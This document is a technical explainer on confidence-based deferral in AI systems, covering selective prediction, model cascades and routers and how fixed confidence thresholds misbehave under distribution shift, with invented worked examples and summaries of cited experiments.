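# How confidence-based deferral fails under distribution shift, and how to test for and repair the failure

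## What confidence-based deferral is and what it assumes

Confidence-based deferral is a way to have an AI system answer only some of the requests it receives. For each request, the system computes a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system accepts its answer. Otherwise it defers by declining to answer, calling a larger model or passing the request to a person. The scheme appeals to engineers because they can apply it to a finished model without retraining, by choosing a score and a threshold.

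The engineer sets the threshold using a calibration set, a batch of labelled examples that shows which scores went with wrong answers. The scheme therefore assumes that later inputs will resemble that batch. Any difference between the inputs or pipeline used for tuning and those in use counts as distribution shift, and the threshold does not adjust by itself when a shift happens.

### Three forms of deferral

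In selective prediction, the simplest form of confidence-based deferral, the system answers when its confidence score clears the threshold and abstains otherwise. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a diagnostic classifier that handles patients with high scores and flags the rest for a doctor. The classifier makes fewer errors on the cases it keeps, and doctors save time on the easy ones, but a doctor must be available to take the flagged patients. Whatever handles deferred inputs, here the doctor, is called the fallback.

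A cascade arranges several models in order, cheapest first. In the version described by Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), a model's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any answer. If the first model's confidence exceeds its threshold, the cascade returns that model's answer and stops. Otherwise, it runs the next model and compares that model's confidence with its own threshold. If it reaches the last model, it returns that model's answer whatever the confidence. Generated text has no single probability of this kind, so the language-model cascade in *RouteNLP* (2026) measures uncertainty by averaging one minus the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. If uncertainty is high, the request goes up a tier.

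Cascades are usually used to save money. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per request and a large one costs 10. A cascade that defers 30% of requests costs 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per request on average, against 10 for sending everything to the large model. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that the cost of a query includes every model the cascade invoked. A deferred request here therefore costs 11 units, and a cascade that defers more than 90% of requests costs more than sending everything to the large model. The final stage can also be a human. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) describes a chain that runs from a small model to a larger one and then to a human expert.

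*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routers, which pick one model from the query alone before any model has responded, from cascades, which judge an existing response. RouteLLM, one of the routers it surveys, was trained on human votes in Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. For each new query, it estimates the probability that a strong, expensive model would beat a weak, cheap one. This estimate serves as a confidence score, although it is based on the query rather than on an answer. A router avoids the cascade's expense of paying for two models on the same query, but it has less information to go on. The baseline it must beat is sending every input to the best single model, the one that does best on average. Moslem and Kelleher report that well-designed routers can beat this baseline by exploiting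 the specialities of different models, and that production systems often put a router in front of a cascade.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

The statistical theory behind confidence-based deferral goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a decision problem in which the machine could reject a character, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the name "selective classification" for this reject option and described it as a trade-off between coverage and risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv,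 2017) applied it to deep neural networks, with a procedure that turns a target error rate into a confidence threshold.

The definitions need a model f, a score s and a threshold θ. The selection function g(x) equals 1 when s(x) ≥ θ and 0 otherwise, and the loss ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage

E is the average over inputs x and their true answers y. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Both depend on θ, and plotting selective risk against coverage for every θ gives the risk–coverage curve.

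The table lists ten invented answers, enough to draw a risk-coverage curve, sorted by score. The last two columns give the coverage and selective risk when the threshold equals the score in that row, so that the system accepts that answer and every answer above it.

| Answer | Score | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
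| 3 | 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.84 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.77 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.70 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.62 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.55 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The curve has coverage on the horizontal axis, and lower is better at every point. It stays at zero up to 30% coverage, then jumps to 25% when answer 4, a mistake with a high score, is included. It falls to 14% as three correct answers are added, then rises to 30%, the model's error rate on all the answers.

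A perfect score would have ranked all seven right answers first. The risk would then stay at zero up to 70% coverage. Beyond that, errors are unavoidable, and the risk would rise to 12.5% at 80% coverage and to the same 30% at full coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the general rule that if the model is right on a fraction a of all inputs, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c ≤ a, and a/c when c > a. The paper calls the difference between this ideal and the actual accuracy the selective-classification gap. In the example, the gap at 70% coverage is 14 percentage points, all of it due to answer 4.

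With thousands of examples, the curve becomes much smoother. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and reached 93.5% accuracy. They split the validation images at random into halves of about 5,000, chose thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. The error rate was 4.9% when they accepted 96% of the test images and 0.9% when they accepted 79%.

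### Ranking quality and calibrated scores

A confidence score can be good in two ways. The first is ranking quality, which is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table above has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21 ≈ 0.76.

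Calibration is about the numbers themselves. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value t, the answers with score t are right a fraction t of the time:

Pr(answer is right | score = t) = t

A score can rank answers well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose that, for the same ten answers, a score gave all seven right ones 0.99 and all three wrong ones 0.95. The ranking would be perfect, and any threshold between the two values would remove every error. But the score would be badly calibrated, because every answer scored 0.95 would be wrong. If the score were instead 0.7 for all ten, it would be perfectly calibrated, because seven of the ten are right. It would also be useless for deferral, because the system could only accept all the answers or none, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

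The risk–coverage curve depends only on how the scores are ranked. Halving every score in the table preserves the order and therefore the curve. But the highest score would then be 0.49, so the old threshold of 0.70 would defer every request. A threshold of 0.35 would recover the same seven answers. Rabanser and Papernot prove that, in general, a rescaling that preserves order leaves the accepted answers unchanged at any given coverage. They also tested this on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before they become probabilities, consistently improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Averaging five independently trained networks, which can change the order, narrowed the gap the most.

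If a system's confidence scores are calibrated, its deferral threshold can be calculated from how bad a deferral is compared with an error. In Chow's formulation, as Liang and colleagues present it, a deferral is ε times as bad as an error, where ε is less than 1, and the best rule accepts an answer when its chance of being wrong is below ε. If asking a doctor is a fifth as bad as a misdiagnosis, the system should accept answers with confidence above 0.8. This works only if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. If the score merely ranks answers well, choosing the threshold requires labelled examples.

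Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, note that a score orders answers poorly if it is well calibrated on some inputs and inflated on others, because wrong answers from the inflated group rank above right answers from the well-calibrated group. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that a classifier's highest probability is an optimal score if it is calibrated. The constant score of 0.7 doesn't contradict this, because the proof requires calibration for each individual input, which is a far stronger condition than being right on average among all inputs that share a score.

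In a cascade, even a perfect ranking of the first model's answers may be the wrong thing to have. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best possible rule for two models, which is to defer when

Pr(model 2 is right on x) − Pr(model 1 is right on x) > c

where c is the cost of calling model 2. Confidence-based deferral looks only at the second term. It loses nothing when the two quantities put inputs in the same order, for example when the large model is equally reliable on everything. It can lose a lot when the large model is a specialist. Inputs on which the small model does poorly and the large one does worse have low scores, so the cascade pays to make them worse.

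### Exchangeability, and four ways to lose it

Every threshold tuned on examples relies on one assumption about the requests that come later. Coverage and selective risk are averages over a distribution of inputs, and the calibration set shows what they are for the distribution it came from. To carry the numbers over, the engineer has to assume exchangeability: calibration examples and later inputs could trade places without changing the statistics. *WATCH* (2025) gives the formal version. If z₁ to zₙ are the calibration examples and zₙ₊₁ is the next live one, their joint distribution F must be the same for every reordering σ:

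F(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = F(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n+1))

Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption, and so does a random split of a single dataset. That is why the thresholds that Geifman and El-Yaniv chose on half of their images held up on the other half. Deployment doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) names drift over time and correlation between data points as common ways for it to fail. *RouteNLP*, which sets its thresholds on 500 examples for each task and model tier, notes that distribution shift violates the condition its error limit depends on.

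The mildest-looking violation is a mixture shift, in which the kinds of input stay the same and only their proportions change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) studies it for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers with a guarantee on set coverage, which is how often the set contains the correct answer. If live traffic has a larger share of inputs from a harder domain than the calibration set did, set coverage falls below the guaranteed level. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee failed when an ordinary test set was resampled to change the proportions of the labels, even though every image came from the original test set.

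Inputs can also come from a new domain or task. Heng and Soh distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the possible answers stay the same, as when a model trained on photographs of cats receives paintings of cats. In semantic shift, new classes appear, and a classifier with a fixed list of labels is wrong on every input whose true label is not on the list. Kamath and colleagues trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about text passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another set. They used the model's highest probability as its confidence score. When the accepted answers had to be 80% accurate, the model could answer 48% of the questions. If its scores had ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, it could have answered 75%. Much of the gap arose because the scores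 were too high on the unfamiliar questions.

Inputs can also be degraded while the task stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot tested on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, and the curve fell further below its ideal as the corruptions became more severe. The gap also widened on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital, which produced its images differently but did not deliberately corrupt them.

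The last way is a changed pipeline, which can happen even when the inputs stay the same. An engineer may rewrite the prompt, the provider may update the model, or someone may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Liang and colleagues stress that a risk–coverage curve belongs to a particular pair of classifier and score. If either changes, the old calibration examples no longer describe the current system, since the same question may now produce a different answer with a different score. The scores may move very little after such an edit, but this has to be measured, because nothing in the definitions guarantees that a small edit is harmless. Replacing only the large model in a cascade can change which requests are worth deferring, even though the small model's scores stay the same.

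## What goes wrong when the inputs change

An invented service, a cascade of one small model and one large one, illustrates how a shift affects a fixed threshold. When the engineer sets the threshold, 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard. The system accepts the small model's answer on 90% of the easy requests, and 5% of those answers are wrong. It accepts the small model's answer on 40% of the hard requests, and 25% of those are wrong. The large model is right on 85% of the requests that reach it. A call to the small model costs 1 unit and a call to the large one costs 20.

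Out of 1,000 requests, the system accepts 720 easy answers, of which 36 are wrong, and 80 hard ones, of which 20 are wrong. Coverage is therefore 80% and selective risk is 56/800 = 7%. The other 200 requests go to the large model, which gets 170 right, so the service gets 744 + 170 = 914 right in total. The average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units per request.

The same sums work for any mix. If inputs of kind k make up a share w of the traffic, the system accepts a fraction a of them, and a fraction e of the accepted answers are wrong, then:

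coverage = Σ wₖaₖ

selective risk = Σ wₖaₖeₖ / Σ wₖaₖ

The threshold affects a and e. The engineer can't control w, and a new kind of input adds terms that were never measured on the calibration set. The table gives the results for four changes, with the threshold unchanged.

| Situation | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per request | Accuracy of the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the engineer sets the threshold | 80% | 7% | 5 | 91% |
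| Mixture shift | 60% | 13% | 9 | 86% |
| New domain, scores too high | 82.5% | 21% | 4.5 | 80% |
| New domain, scores too low | 45% | 7% | 12 | 89% |
| Mixture shift with a weaker fallback | 60% | 13% | 9 | 72% |

### Four failures in one service

In the mixture shift, easy requests fall to 40% of the traffic and hard ones rise to 60%. The small model's acceptance and error rates on each kind stay the same. Coverage drops to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60%, and hard requests go from 10% of the accepted answers to 40%, which raises selective risk from 7% to 13%. The system defers twice as many requests, but that isn't enough to keep the risk at 7%. An operator who has no labels and watches only coverage could easily conclude that the service has become more cautious, when its accepted answers are wrong almost twice as often.

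Now suppose instead that half the traffic comes from a new domain and the other half keeps the original mix. The small model's scores stay high on the new requests, so the system accepts 85% of them, and 35% of those answers are wrong. Coverage rises slightly to 82.5%, and cost falls to 4.5 units. But the system now accepts wrong answers on 177 of every 1,000 requests, up from 56, and selective risk is 21%. This is the most dangerous of the four cases because coverage and cost, the two numbers an operator can measure without labels, have both improved a little.

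Scores can also come out too low. If the system accepts only 10% of the new half, and 5% of those answers are wrong, selective risk stays at about 7%. But the large model now receives 550 of every 1,000 requests instead of 200, and the cost per request rises from 5 units to 12. If the fallback is a person, the queue is nearly three times as long.

The bill can get worse than that when the score itself is expensive. Some scores require the small model to answer each request several times, so that the system can measure how much the answers disagree. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, work out when such a cascade stops paying for itself. With k answers per request, a deferral rate r and a large model that costs γ times as much per call as the small one, the cascade costs k + rγ against γ for sending everything to the large model. It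 is cheaper only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

In the invented service, γ is 20. With one answer per request, the cascade costs less than the large model alone until it defers 95% of requests. With ten answers, the limit is 50%, and the service would cost 14 units per request at the start and 21 after the shift, more than the 20 for always using the large model. Pishehvar and colleagues found that, on arithmetic word problems, a cascade with ten answers per request cost 16.7 units, against 12 for the large model alone. Using five answers cut the cost to 11.6 with almost no loss in the quality of the score. They estimated γ from the sizes of the models, which is only a rough guide to what a provider would charge.

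The remaining failure happens when the fallback, the large model, also struggles with the requests it now receives. Suppose that in the 40/60 mixture it gets 50% of them right instead of 85%. The service's accuracy then falls from 86% to 72%. Coverage, selective risk and cost are the same as in the plain mixture shift, because none of them depends on the large model's answers. An operator who checks a weekly sample of accepted answers would miss the drop unless they also checked deferred ones.

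### Image cascades under noise and blur

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, found three of these patterns in image classifiers. Their cascade puts a small convolutional network in front of a ResNet-18, a standard, modest-sized image network. They trained both on clean CIFAR images, then fine-tuned the small network with Gatekeeper, a method that rewards high confidence on images the network classifies correctly and pushes its probabilities towards uniform on those it gets wrong. The cascade accepts the small network's answer when its highest probability is at least 0.7. They took this threshold from the original Gatekeeper design and kept it for every test.

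On clean CIFAR-10 images, the cascade's accuracy was 0.922, close to the large network's 0.941 and far above the small network's 0.752 before fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 0.744, 0.771 and 0.357, in the same order.

For the tests under shift they used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, versions of the same test images with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at five levels of severity. They measured the accuracy of each network and of the cascade, and also the quality of the deferral decisions. For that, they plot the cascade's accuracy at every deferral rate r and compare the curve with two others, one for deferring at random and one for an ideal choice of which images to defer:

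deferral quality = ∫ (actual − random) dr / ∫ (ideal − random) dr

A value of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images made deferral decisions much worse. At the mildest noise level, the large network classified 84% of images correctly and the small one 67%, so deferring could still have helped a lot. But deferral quality under noise fell from 0.686 to about 0.35, and Mitra and colleagues estimate that better deferral would have made the cascade about 19 points more accurate. Because the deferral quality measure covers every deferral rate, moving the threshold cannot restore the old trade-off between accuracy and computation. An engineer could recover accuracy only by sending many more images to the large network.

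The cascade's accuracy in this experiment is hard to reconcile with the small network's. Across the five noise levels, the cascade's accuracy ranged from about 0.58 down to 0.38, while the small network alone reached 0.67 at the mildest level. A cascade that deferred at random should score between its two networks. Deferral quality was still positive, so the more likely explanation is that fine-tuning left the small network inside the cascade weaker under noise than the one measured separately. Mitra and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The direction of the result seems reliable, but the 19 points are best read as an estimate.

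On CIFAR-100, the cascade's accuracy fell from 0.744 on clean images to about 0.46 at the mildest noise level and about 0.10 at the worst. At the worst level both networks had similarly low accuracy, so no way of choosing which images to defer could have helped much. This is an extreme case of the invented service's weaker fallback. Mitra and colleagues suggest that the number of classes decides which failure appears, since a ten-class problem leaves the large network enough margin to withstand the noise. Their evidence is two datasets and one pair of networks, so this is only a plausible guess.

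The last test used short sequences in which an image degrades gradually over 30 frames. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.922 to between 0.80 and 0.85, depending on the type of degradation. The cascade should have deferred more often as its small network got worse, but it deferred less, on 34–39% of images instead of 50.5%. On CIFAR-100 the deferral rate fell from 78.7% to 59–62% while accuracy dropped from 0.744 to between 0.51 and 0.59. Predictions also changed less often from one frame to the next, and weather effects cut the rate of change by 67% on CIFAR-10. An engineer who took this steadier output as a sign of health would have been wrong, because the cascade was consistently relying on a network that was making more mistakes.

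The experiments used small networks and tiny images, and the error bars show variation between types of damage, not between training runs. The same paper reports energy savings of up to tenfold, which are hard to reconcile with the deferral rates, because a cascade that sends 79% of CIFAR-100 images to the large network could hardly use only a tenth of that network's energy. The accuracy and deferral results don't depend on the energy estimates.

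Deferral also fell under shift in a larger visual task. *CLOSER* (2026) concerns robots that search for a named object, with a visual model that judges whether the robot has found it. The baseline was a verifier with a two-way verdict and a threshold, which the researchers chose once on HM3D, a collection of scanned indoor spaces, and then kept fixed. Its deferral rate was 81.4% on held-out HM3D views, 63.7% on a second collection called MP3D, and 46.8% on a set of difficult rendered views. Its rate of false stops, where the robot stops when it should not, rose from 12.6% to 23.4% across the same three sets. The paper's own method trains the verifier to give "uncertain" as a third verdict. Its deferral rate fell only from 84.6% to 79.2%, and its false stops rose from 7.5% to 9.8%. The thresholded verifier was the baseline to beat, so someone trying to make it work might have done better.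 Still, it deferred less and made more errors under shift, as the invented service does when its scores on a new domain are too high.

### Language-model cascades

Much of the evidence on language models comes from comparing benchmarks rather than observing changes in live traffic. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a cascade for judging which of two responses is better. The first stage is JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities and no text. If its confidence is below the threshold, the pair goes to GPT-6 Astra, which cost about 277 times as much per judgment. They chose a threshold of 0.9 on 96 labelled pairs, then tested it unchanged on 1,610 others from two benchmarks. RewardBench consists mostly of ordinary preference judgments, while JudgeBench has harder questions of correctness in mathematics, coding, reasoning and expert knowledge.

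| Held-out pairs | Share deferred | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone | Accuracy against GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 27% | +1.3 points |
| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 67% | −0.7 points |
| Both (1,610) | 31.5% | 41% | +0.9 points |

The threshold kept accuracy close to GPT-6's on both benchmarks, but the saving shrank from almost three quarters on RewardBench to a third on JudgeBench. The combined row holds only for a mix that is 83% RewardBench. With equal numbers of pairs from each benchmark, the same threshold would defer about 45% of them. On the full benchmarks, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of the RewardBench verdicts that cleared 0.9 and on 5.7% of the JudgeBench verdicts that did. The invented service's 5% and 25% therefore exaggerate a real contrast between easy and hard inputs, and a different mix would change both coverage and selective risk.

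An average over both benchmarks can hide a failure. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback instead, the same selection procedure chose a threshold of 0.7. The cascade then did 0.8 points better than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points worse on JudgeBench, where it deferred only 28.5% of pairs. That is a gain of about 11 pairs and a loss of about 13, which nearly cancel in the total. Li and colleagues point out that only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

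JEV made more confident errors when the style of the responses misled it. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, its error rate was 1.5% when the better response was the more elaborately written one, and 7.9% when the worse response was. JEV did worse on a sample of 200 general responses, where the judges had to decide without a reference text whether a response contained a hallucination. It agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, but its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so no threshold could have separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Deferring to GPT-5.4, a much more expensive judge, would have improved accuracy very little, because it agreed with the labels only 56% of the time. It was also even more confident than JEV.

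A rise in deferral can be justified. Li and colleagues later ran the cascade on two new workloads, where the old threshold of 0.9 would have deferred 60% of the pairs, almost double the earlier rate, and cost 62% of GPT-6's fee instead of 41%. JEV alone was right on 76% of pairs there and GPT-6 on 90%, so most of the extra spending would have gone on pairs that needed a better judge. The deferral rate alone cannot distinguish this case from one where the small model's scores drop but its accuracy does not.

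The fallback can also make the same errors as the first stage. On JudgeBench, JEV made 75 errors, and GPT-6 made the same mistake on 15 of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested JEV as a first stage for grading against a written rubric and found the most overlap in errors among the answers the cascade accepts from JEV. In JEV's top confidence band, other judges repeated between 80.5% and 92.8% of its errors, depending on the test. A cascade can beat its fallback only on cases that the first-stage judge gets right and the fallback misses, and the best cascade on each test with graded scales had at most 14 such cases. Confidence ranked JEV's errors reasonably well on most datasets in that study, but on ELLIPSE, a set of essays, the AUROC was 0.49 and the error rate was about the same at every level of confidence.

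Pishehvar and colleagues found that falling back to a larger model can fail when neither model knows the answer. They tested a pair of Google's open Gemma models, one about twelve times the size of the other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model got 37.2% of 250 questions right and the large one got 48.4%. Choosing the better model for each question would have raised this to 57.2%. On PopQA, which asks for facts about obscure people and things, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions in a preliminary sample, and the small model got none right that the large one got wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues concluded that the remedy was to look up the missing facts instead of calling a bigger model. They didn't test a service that moves from one benchmark to the other. But if users of a mathematics service started asking trivia questions, the small model's uncertainty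 could be perfectly accurate and the service would still pay for a large model that doesn't know the answers either.

### Why the best rule needs both models

The theory behind this last failure is the optimal deferral rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues, and the derivation is short. Write η₁(x) and η₂(x) for the two models' chances of being right on input x, and c for the cost of calling the second. Accepting the first model's answer carries an expected loss of 1 − η₁(x). Deferring carries an expected loss of 1 − η₂(x) + c. Deferring is better when

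1 − η₂(x) + c < 1 − η₁(x), that is, when η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c

The cost c can represent an engineer's limit on the share of requests sent to the second model instead of an amount of money, because some value of c produces the same decisions as that limit.

In an example with a deferral cost c of 0.1, the small model has a 50% chance of being right on request A and the large model has a 95% chance. On request B, the chances are 30% and 35%. Confidence-based deferral sends B to the large model first, because the small model is less sure of it. The optimal rule sends A and keeps B, because only on A does the large model's advantage, η₂ − η₁, exceed c. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong decision increases the expected loss by the distance between η₂ − η₁ and c, so deferring B adds 0.05 and keeping A adds 0.35.

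Even if the small model's scores stayed perfectly calibrated after a distribution shift, the threshold would defer the wrong requests if the large model's strengths had changed. In the invented service with the weaker fallback, suppose the small model would have been right on 45% of the requests it deferred. The large model is right on 50% of them, which adds 2 points to the accuracy of the whole service, but large-model calls account for 8 of the 9 units that each request costs.

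Pishehvar and colleagues scored GSM8K questions by semantic entropy, which rises when the small model's ten answers disagree in meaning. The score predicted whether the small model was wrong with an AUROC of 0.871, and whether deferring would help, meaning that the small model was wrong and the large one right, with an AUROC of 0.734. On a second sample of 150 questions, the two figures were 0.863 and 0.648. Pishehvar and colleagues attribute the drop to question difficulty. The small model already gets easy questions right, while on moderately hard ones it fails and the large model succeeds. On the hardest questions both models fail, and the small model is just as uncertain as on the moderately hard ones. Any shift towards harder inputs moves traffic into the range where uncertainty is high and deferring doesn't help.

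Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the specialist case on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The first model was a general classifier, and they trained the second on every dog image and a varying share of the other images. When the second model was trained on all the images, adding its confidence to the deferral rule made little difference. When it saw only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, confidence-based deferral kept sending it images it could not classify, and a rule that used both models' confidence was clearly more accurate. They found similar unhelpful deferrals when they gave some CIFAR-100 classes random labels. Both models were at chance on those classes, but the rule still sent the images to the second model because the first model's confidence was low.

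One experiment on distribution shift used two networks of different sizes, both trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 500 images each and the rest had 50. Both were then tested on equal numbers of images from each class. The larger network did better on the rare classes. Confidence-based deferral did not account for this, and it fell further behind as the training set became more imbalanced.

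A deferral rule is no use in a cascade if it has to call the second model to get that model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network to predict the difference between the two models from the first model's probabilities alone. It did better than plain confidence in all three settings. But it overfitted in one version of the dog experiment, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units, and it gained little when the second model's errors were hard to predict. Because the network is trained on labelled examples that both models have answered, a later shift can make it out of date, as it can a threshold.

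### When deferral changes the inputs

In all the cases so far, the shift came from outside the system. An agent, a language model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result, can cause a shift itself by deferring. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) describes agents that use a small model by default. At each step the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and the system computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the words in that action. If the score is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the small model's. The tasks were household chores described in text, in ALFWorld, and a simple grid world with a locked door.

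One study set the threshold by running the small model alone on 100 tasks and picking the value that would have triggered an average of five large-model calls per task. This avoids the cost of the large model during calibration, but every calibration score then comes from a run in which the small model made all the earlier decisions. In use, the large model's actions change the environment and the history in the small model's prompt, which changes the scores at every later step.

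Suppose that during calibration the small model goes to the wrong room at step 8 and wanders for the next 20 steps, growing less certain. Those high uncertainty scores all go into the choice of threshold. In use, the large model takes over at step 9 and finds the right room, so the 20 uncertain steps never occur and the threshold triggers fewer calls than planned. It could also trigger more calls than planned, if the large model's choices lead to situations less familiar to the small model. Piatrashyn and colleagues observed the first part of this example in failed runs on ALFWorld, where the small model became more uncertain as it got further off course and most calls to the large model came late.

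They describe the resulting gap between planned and actual calls as slight. Five calls per task would be about 21% of the steps in the calibration runs, which averaged 24 steps, and the large model took about 15% of the steps on ALFWorld. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because run length can change too. Performance did not suffer. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the agent completed 80.8% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone and 77.0% when Qwen3-80B deferred at random steps. The 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.2 alone is little more than the statistical uncertainty.

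Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest removing the gap by calibrating during a warm-up period with deferral switched on and adjusting the threshold until the average number of calls is right, but they did not test this. They also used the threshold only to keep the number of calls near a target, which is an easy requirement. If they had chosen it to keep the error rate of accepted actions below a limit, the same change in the scores could have broken that limit with little change in the number of calls.

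## Choosing a confidence score for unfamiliar inputs

In the invented service, the same threshold failed in opposite ways depending on whether the small model's scores were too high or too low on the new requests. The direction of that error depends partly on how the engineer computes the score, and there are five common ways to compute it.

| Score | How the system computes it | Extra cost per request | Training on labelled examples |
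|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | Read off the probability the model gives its own answer | None | No |
| Agreement | Ask the model several times and measure how often the answers match | Several more runs | No |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for its chance of being right | A few more words of output | No |
| Probe | Feed the model's internal activations to a small classifier that predicts success | Very little | Yes |
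| Error predictor | Feed features of the input and the answer to a separate model that predicts mistakes | Little | Yes |

A classifier produces a raw output f for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

The score is the highest of these probabilities, and many papers call it MaxProb. For generated text, the usual equivalent is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

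A probe reads hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the small model passes to the next. It can run as soon as the model has processed the question, so it can defer a request before the model starts to answer. Agreement needs several finished answers, and an error predictor usually needs one.

### Why a score can stay high far from the training data

Two lines of research make opposite predictions about output probability on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can rise towards certainty as an input moves away from the data. Their proof covers networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As long as the same units stay active, such a network only multiplies its input by fixed weights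 and adds constants. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some value of α the set of active units stops changing, and the raw output for class k becomes

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ belong to that class. The top class's lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 1. If there are two classes and the lead is 0.5α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.993 at α = 10. The argument needs only that no two classes have identical weights, which holds for practically any trained network. Temperature scaling divides the lead by a constant, so it only delays the effect.

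The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested real networks by scaling up random noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When they forced the values back into that range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

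Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a constant, the single output that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that constant is a probability of 0.1 for each class, so the classifier's confidence should fall. They measured the drift on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and both convolutional and transformer networks. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data.

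Kang and colleagues observe that a trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in its input. Activations from familiar inputs lie mostly along those directions, while activations from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. Kang and colleagues found that the bias terms alone produce something close to the optimal constant. A possible reason is that networks learn this constant before they learn to use the input, as Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*.

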